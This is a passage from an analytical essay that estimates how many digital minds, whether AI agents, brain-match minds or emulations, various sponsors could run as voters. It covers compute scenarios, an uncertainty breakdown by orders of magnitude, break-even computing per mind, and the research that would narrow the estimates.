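| Shiller's scenario | Yearly chip spending at its peak | FLOP/s in 2030 | FLOP/s in 2050 | Brain-match minds in 2050 | Emulations in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
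| Highly conservative | $0.1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 31 million | 31,000 |
| Rather conservative | $0.3 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 600 million | 600,000 |
| Moderate | $1 trillion | 6.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9.8 billion | 9.8 million |
| Rather optimistic | $2.5 trillion | 7.1 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 120 billion | 120 million |
| Highly optimistic | $5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 930 billion | 930 million |

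The highly conservative scenario keeps chip designs and production at their 2025 levels, so the total stops growing once new chips only replace worn-out ones. In the moderate scenario, production capacity grows tenfold by 2032 and computing per dollar doubles four times. In the highly optimistic one, production grows 50-fold and computing per dollar doubles nine times. Shiller warns that none of the five scenarios deserves much weight on its own, and that a breakthrough could push growth beyond even the highest.

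In the moderate scenario, the world's chips could run enough brain-match minds to equal the number of registered voters in the United States soon after 2030, the number in India by 2035 and the number of adults in the world by 2040. Emulations would not reach any of these totals by 2050 in that scenario. They could equal the number of registered voters in the United States or India by then only in the highly optimistic scenario.

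Even the later dates in the crossing table are therefore optimistic by Shiller's standards. If the total computing power of the world's chips grew 2.5-fold a year until 2030 and 1.49-fold a year afterwards, it would reach about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP/s by 2050, close to his highest scenario.

Dean's forecast for 2027 gives large numbers much sooner because it assumes one company will develop superhuman AI researchers that year. In its summary, a million copies run at 50 times human speed on 6% of the company's computing. If the company used all its chips to run copies at human speed, it could run about 830 million, or roughly 500 million on the detailed forecast's figures. Dean expects major gains in software efficiency by the end of 2027 and assumes specialised inference chips, while most of the crossing dates assume no software progress.

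The survey *Futures with Digital Minds*, by Caviola and Saad, asked experts how many years after the first digital mind arrives the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans, Shiller reports. Welfare capacity is how much a being's life can go well or badly for it, so it need not match the number of voters. A billion minds with very faint experiences might have less welfare capacity than a million people, but under one person, one vote they would have a thousand times as many votes.

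The growth formula can also be used to answer the survey's question, if every instance is assumed to have the same welfare capacity as a human. With all the chips at the end of 2026, thinking-pace agents could match a thousand, a million and a billion humans during the jump, and a trillion about six years later at 2.5-fold growth. Brain-match minds would match a thousand and a million humans during the jump, a billion after about four years and a trillion after 12. The trillion-mind figures assume that 2.5-fold growth continues well into the 2030s, which is unlikely because electricity and spending are limited.

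## Which assumptions drive the answer

If the law doesn't specify what kind of mind can vote, the assumption about which kind will qualify accounts for about two thirds of the uncertainty in the number of voters. Chip prices and utilization account for about 1% each. Because the factors are all multiplied or divided, the one with the widest range of plausible values adds the most uncertainty.

### The range of each factor

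Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, measure uncertainty about each factor in the Drake equation by the number of orders of magnitude (tenfold steps) that its plausible values cover. The equation multiplies seven factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains. The same measure works for the factors in an estimate of digital voters. For example, a utilization between 5% and 30% covers log10(30 ÷ 5), or about 0.8 orders of magnitude.

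| Factor | Plausible range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per mind, any type | 10^12 to 10^18 FLOP/s | 6 |
| Computing per mind, agents only | 76,000 to 24 million tokens a day, at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token | 2.6 |
| Computing per mind, brain-match only | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 4 |
| Duty cycle | One day a year to always running | 2.6 |
| Sponsor's computing budget | $1 billion to $330 billion a year | 2.5 |
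| Share of hardware given to voters | 1% to 100% | 2 |
| Hardware growth over five years | 7-fold to 98-fold | 1.1 |
| Utilization | 5% to 30% | 0.8 |
| Chip price | $2 to $12 an hour | 0.8 |

Some of these ranges are judgments. The share of hardware depends on how badly the sponsor wants votes, and the range of 1% to 100% is a guess. That range happens to be as wide as the one Shiller finds most plausible for the share of the world's computing used for digital minds.

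The chip prices come from a cloud vendor's guide, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026). Most single chips rent for $2 to $7 an hour, and the high end is for eight-chip servers from the largest cloud companies. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025) lists Amazon's price for reserved blocks of chips as $5.97 per H100, which is within that range.

Hardware grows 7-fold in five years if spending stays flat and 98-fold if computing grows 2.5-fold a year. Some estimates of past growth are higher. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But five more years at that rate would multiply the stock by 390, more than the world's current electricity supply could power. Dean expected 2.25-fold annual growth through 2027, which would multiply the stock by 58 if it lasted five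 years.

### Why a central guess can mislead

Multiplying the best guess for each factor hides how far off the result could be. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and it is practically impossible for it to have none. Drawing the factors at random instead gives a galaxy with no intelligent life 21% of the time.

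The same mistake is possible with voters. The United States could run about 4 million brain-match minds on 1% of its output, far fewer than its 211 million active registered voters. To match that number on the same budget, each mind would have to run on 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s or less. If Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a 90% interval and the requirement is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), the chance that the requirement is low enough is about 8%.

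The average number of minds under the same assumptions is about 200 million, 50 times the median. A few scenarios in which minds are extremely cheap raise the average that much, so the median is a better guide to what a sponsor should expect.

### Splitting the uncertainty

*Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010), a nuclear physics paper, gives the rule for combining independent log-normal factors. If the answer is A^a × B^b, then on a logarithmic scale:

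variance of the answer = a² × variance of A + b² × variance of B

Dividing by a factor gives it an exponent of −1, and the square of −1 is 1, so factors in the denominator count just as much as factors in the numerator. If every range covers the same percentage of its distribution, its width is proportional to the standard deviation, which gives:

share of the uncertainty = width² ÷ sum of all the squared widths

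Suppose four factors have widths of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 orders of magnitude. Their squares are 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 21.25, so the factors' shares of the total are about 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%. The width of the whole answer is the square root of 21.25, or about 4.6 orders. This is less than the sum of the four widths, 7.5, because the factors are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (2014) states that, for rough calculations in general, the logarithm of the error grows with the square root of the number of terms.

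The agent range in the table also uses this rule. Tokens per day span 2.5 orders of magnitude and FLOP per token spans 0.8, for a combined range of 2.6.

The next table applies the rule to all seven factors, first with the type of mind left open and then with it fixed.

| Factor | Any type of mind | Agents only | Brain-match only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per mind | 65% | 26% | 45% |
| Duty cycle | 12% | 26% | 19% |
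| Budget | 11% | 24% | 18% |
| Share of hardware | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| Growth over five years | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Utilization | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Chip price | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Width of the whole answer | 7.4 orders | 5.1 orders | 6.0 orders |

If the law accepts only agents, the duty cycle matters as much as computing per mind, and the budget matters almost as much. For brain-match minds, computing per mind still matters most, because estimates of how much computing a brain does vary widely.

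Restricting the vote to emulations would barely reduce the uncertainty. The Oxford workshop's estimates of the computing needed to run one emulation range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. That is 7 orders of magnitude, so computing per mind would account for 72% of the uncertainty.

Sponsors and legislatures mostly decide the budget, the share of hardware and the duty cycle, so anyone asking about a particular sponsor under a particular law can treat these as known. For agents, the range then narrows to 3.0 orders of magnitude. Computing per mind accounts for 73% of that width, growth for 13%, and utilization and chip price for 7% each.

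Long contexts could make utilization much more important. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth usually limits how fast models generate text when contexts are long, and that this would lower utilization in its calculation. Limited memory capacity has a similar effect. With contexts of 262,000 tokens, a GB300 rack holds 270 times fewer minds than its arithmetic speed could support, which is equivalent to cutting utilization from 30% to 0.1%. Including that possibility would raise utilization's share in the agent case from 2% to 18%.

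The assumed growth rate matters more in longer forecasts because growth compounds. Yearly growth of 1.49-fold and 2.5-fold gives results that differ by 0.22 orders of magnitude after one year and 2.2 after ten. After about 12 years this gap is as wide as the range for computing per agent, and after about 18 it is as wide as Carlsmith's range for the brain.

The figures for "any type" are the least reliable, because the three types of mind form separate clusters but a log-normal curve has only one peak. On a log scale, the midpoint between an agent at 10^12 and an emulation at 10^18 is 10^15, which describes neither. It is better to choose a type of mind before estimating anything.

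### Break-even values for a billion voters

A sponsor can run a billion voters only if each one needs less computing than this:

break-even FLOP/s per mind = sponsor's useful FLOP/s ÷ 1 billion

The table assumes that the minds never sleep, that utilization is 0.3, and that the hardware runs only voters. It starts at the end of 2026 and assumes Google still has a quarter of a projected 60 million H100-equivalents.

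| Sponsor | Today | After five years of flat spending | After five years of 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2026 budget, $50 billion | 6.1 × 10^11 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 6.0 × 10^13 |
| Google's fleet | 4.5 × 10^12 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 4.4 × 10^14 |
| United States, 1% of output | 4.0 × 10^12 | 3.0 × 10^13 | 3.9 × 10^14 |
| All the world's AI chips | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^15 |

OpenAI's budget is too small for a billion agents today, even at the bottom of the agent case's range of 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Google and the United States could each run a billion agents at most values in that range. But the count based on OpenAI's token output is 54 agents per H100-equivalent, or 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s per agent. At that rate, Google could run about 810 million agents and the United States about 730 million. After five years of falling chip prices, both would be able to run well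 over a billion.

No single firm or state in the table could run a billion brain-match minds after five years, even with 2.5-fold growth. The American figure at that rate is unrealistic, because yearly spending would have to reach $4.4 trillion, or 13% of the country's current output. Emulations would need more than 500 times the computing power that all the world's chips would have after five years of the same growth.

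A change in the law could raise the break-even values more than five years of growth would. If the law required each mind to run for only one day a year, and the sponsor could spread those days evenly, every break-even value would rise 365-fold. The value for the United States would be 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s today, enough for a billion brain-match voters if the software existed and the chips were available at current prices.

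### Whether FLOP/s and tokens measure minds

One objection is that FLOPs are the wrong unit because, as Shiller points out, they differ in how much information they handle. On his figures, an H100 can do about 67 times as many 8-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. Nvidia's newer B100 is 75% faster than the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic but only half as fast in 64-bit arithmetic, so an emulation that needed 64-bit precision would run more slowly on the newer chip. Yet adding B100s would appear to increase the world's stock of H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI calculates it from 8-bit speed.

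Epoch AI says these conversions are most accurate for training models, because other work often depends more on memory bandwidth. Tokens are no better as a universal unit, as the gap between Epoch AI's two counts of digital workers showed.

Shiller still uses FLOP/s, arguing that other parts of the estimate are less trustworthy. That is reasonable for brain-match minds, where even a 67-fold error (1.8 orders of magnitude) would be small beside Carlsmith's 4 orders. For agents, it is better to run them on a real chip and count them, which avoids having to decide what a FLOP or a token is worth. Whether each running agent is a mind is still disputed, but a law that gave agents votes would have to settle that for electoral purposes.

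### Whether human-level agents will need far more computing

Today's agents lack many human abilities, and adding them might take much more computing. Shiller doubts that size is the main problem. He suggests that current language models may fall short of being minds because of how developers train and design them, in which case a better agent might need no more computing to run.

If he is wrong and each agent needs 3.5 times as much computing, the number of agents that the United States could run today would fall from 730 million to below its number of active registered voters. It would fall below the number of voters on Goa's roll only if each agent needed about 690 times as much.

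A hundredfold increase would leave 7.3 million agents. Making up that loss would take 2.3 years if hardware and software together improved 7.5-fold a year, 5 years with 2.5-fold hardware growth alone, and 11.5 years on a fixed budget with no software gains. The objection is therefore strong against predictions for the next few years and weaker against those for the 2030s. It would remain strong if each year's improvements made agents more capable instead of cheaper to run.

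### When factors move together

The variance split assumes that the factors are independent, but chip prices rise with demand. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Anthropic alone was reportedly increasing its quarterly computing bill from about $3 billion to $6 billion. A sponsor trying to rent millions of chips would also push prices up.

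Suppose the price of computing doubled every time the sponsor's budget rose tenfold. Ten times the money would buy only five times as many voters. The budget's effective range would shrink from 2.5 orders of magnitude to about 1.7, and its share of the uncertainty in the agent case would fall from 24% to 13%. High prices would encourage owners to use their chips more fully and manufacturers to build more, which would partly offset the effect.

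Other links between factors make the uncertainty larger. A legislature that demanded very capable minds might also require them to run for most of the year. Both rules would reduce the number of voters. For two factors that push the answer in the same direction:

combined width² = A² + B² + 2 × r × A × B

Here r is the correlation between the two factors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always move together. For agents, computing per mind and duty cycle each span 2.6 orders of magnitude. Their combined range is 3.7 orders if r is 0, 4.5 if r is 0.5 and 5.2 if r is 1. If the factors are correlated, very high and very low numbers of voters are therefore more likely than the split implies.

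Comparisons between sponsors are more reliable than the totals because the estimates for each sponsor share many of the same errors. If a mind needs ten times as much computing as expected, every sponsor can run a tenth as many. Google's five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would still run about 120 times as many minds as the computing an individual could rent for $1 billion a year.

### Whether law or missing software would stop it first

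There can be no digital voters without both a suitable law and suitable software, however cheap the chips are. A log-normal range cannot represent this possibility, because it never includes zero. Multiplying the number of voters by the probability of a suitable law would not solve the problem, because the result would describe neither a world with the law nor a world without it.

This objection holds for now, but if the barriers fall, cost determines what happens. After a five-year delay, the first owner could start with 7 to 98 times as many voters as today's hardware allows.

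Creating the software might be extremely expensive without adding much to the price of each vote. Carlsmith notes that the image-recognition network ResNet-152 took about a billion times as much computing to train as it uses to classify one image. The cost of training is spread across all the copies, so a $10 billion training bill would come to $10 per voter for a billion voters.

A law that specified which minds qualify to vote and how long they must run would also largely settle the two factors that account for 77% of the uncertainty when any type of mind can vote.

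### Measurements that would narrow the ranges

Researchers could record how many tokens an always-running agent reads and writes in many kinds of work, and time people doing the same work. The existing comparison covers only software tasks. If better data narrowed the range for computing per agent from 2.6 orders of magnitude to 1, the range for the whole estimate, given a known sponsor and law, would narrow from 3.0 orders to 1.9.

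For brain-match minds, neuroscientists could look for the smallest program that reproduces the recorded activity of a piece of cortex, including how it learns. For emulations, the most useful experiment would be to emulate a small animal at several levels of detail and find the coarsest level that preserves what that particular animal had learned.

Nobody can determine the duty cycle by measurement before a legislature writes the rule. Records of how long commercial agents run would at least show which possible rules they could already meet.

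Companies could narrow the range for the share of hardware by publishing how they divide their chips between uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) shows how much disclosure helps. It estimates each developer's computing with a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates the result. The top of the 90% interval is 1.7 times the bottom for OpenAI, which discloses its total power capacity, and 2.5 times the bottom for Google DeepMind, whose parent company does not fully disclose how it splits its chips. A similar model of digital voters could include correlations between inputs and treat the three types of mind separately.

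Quarterly shipment figures, such as those for Google's chips in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, can show early whether growth is nearer 1.49-fold or 2.5-fold a year. The range for utilization would narrow if operators published how many tokens each chip produces.

Chip prices need the least further research, because SemiAnalysis already publishes an hourly index of them. Knowing the exact price would narrow the full agent estimate by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude.
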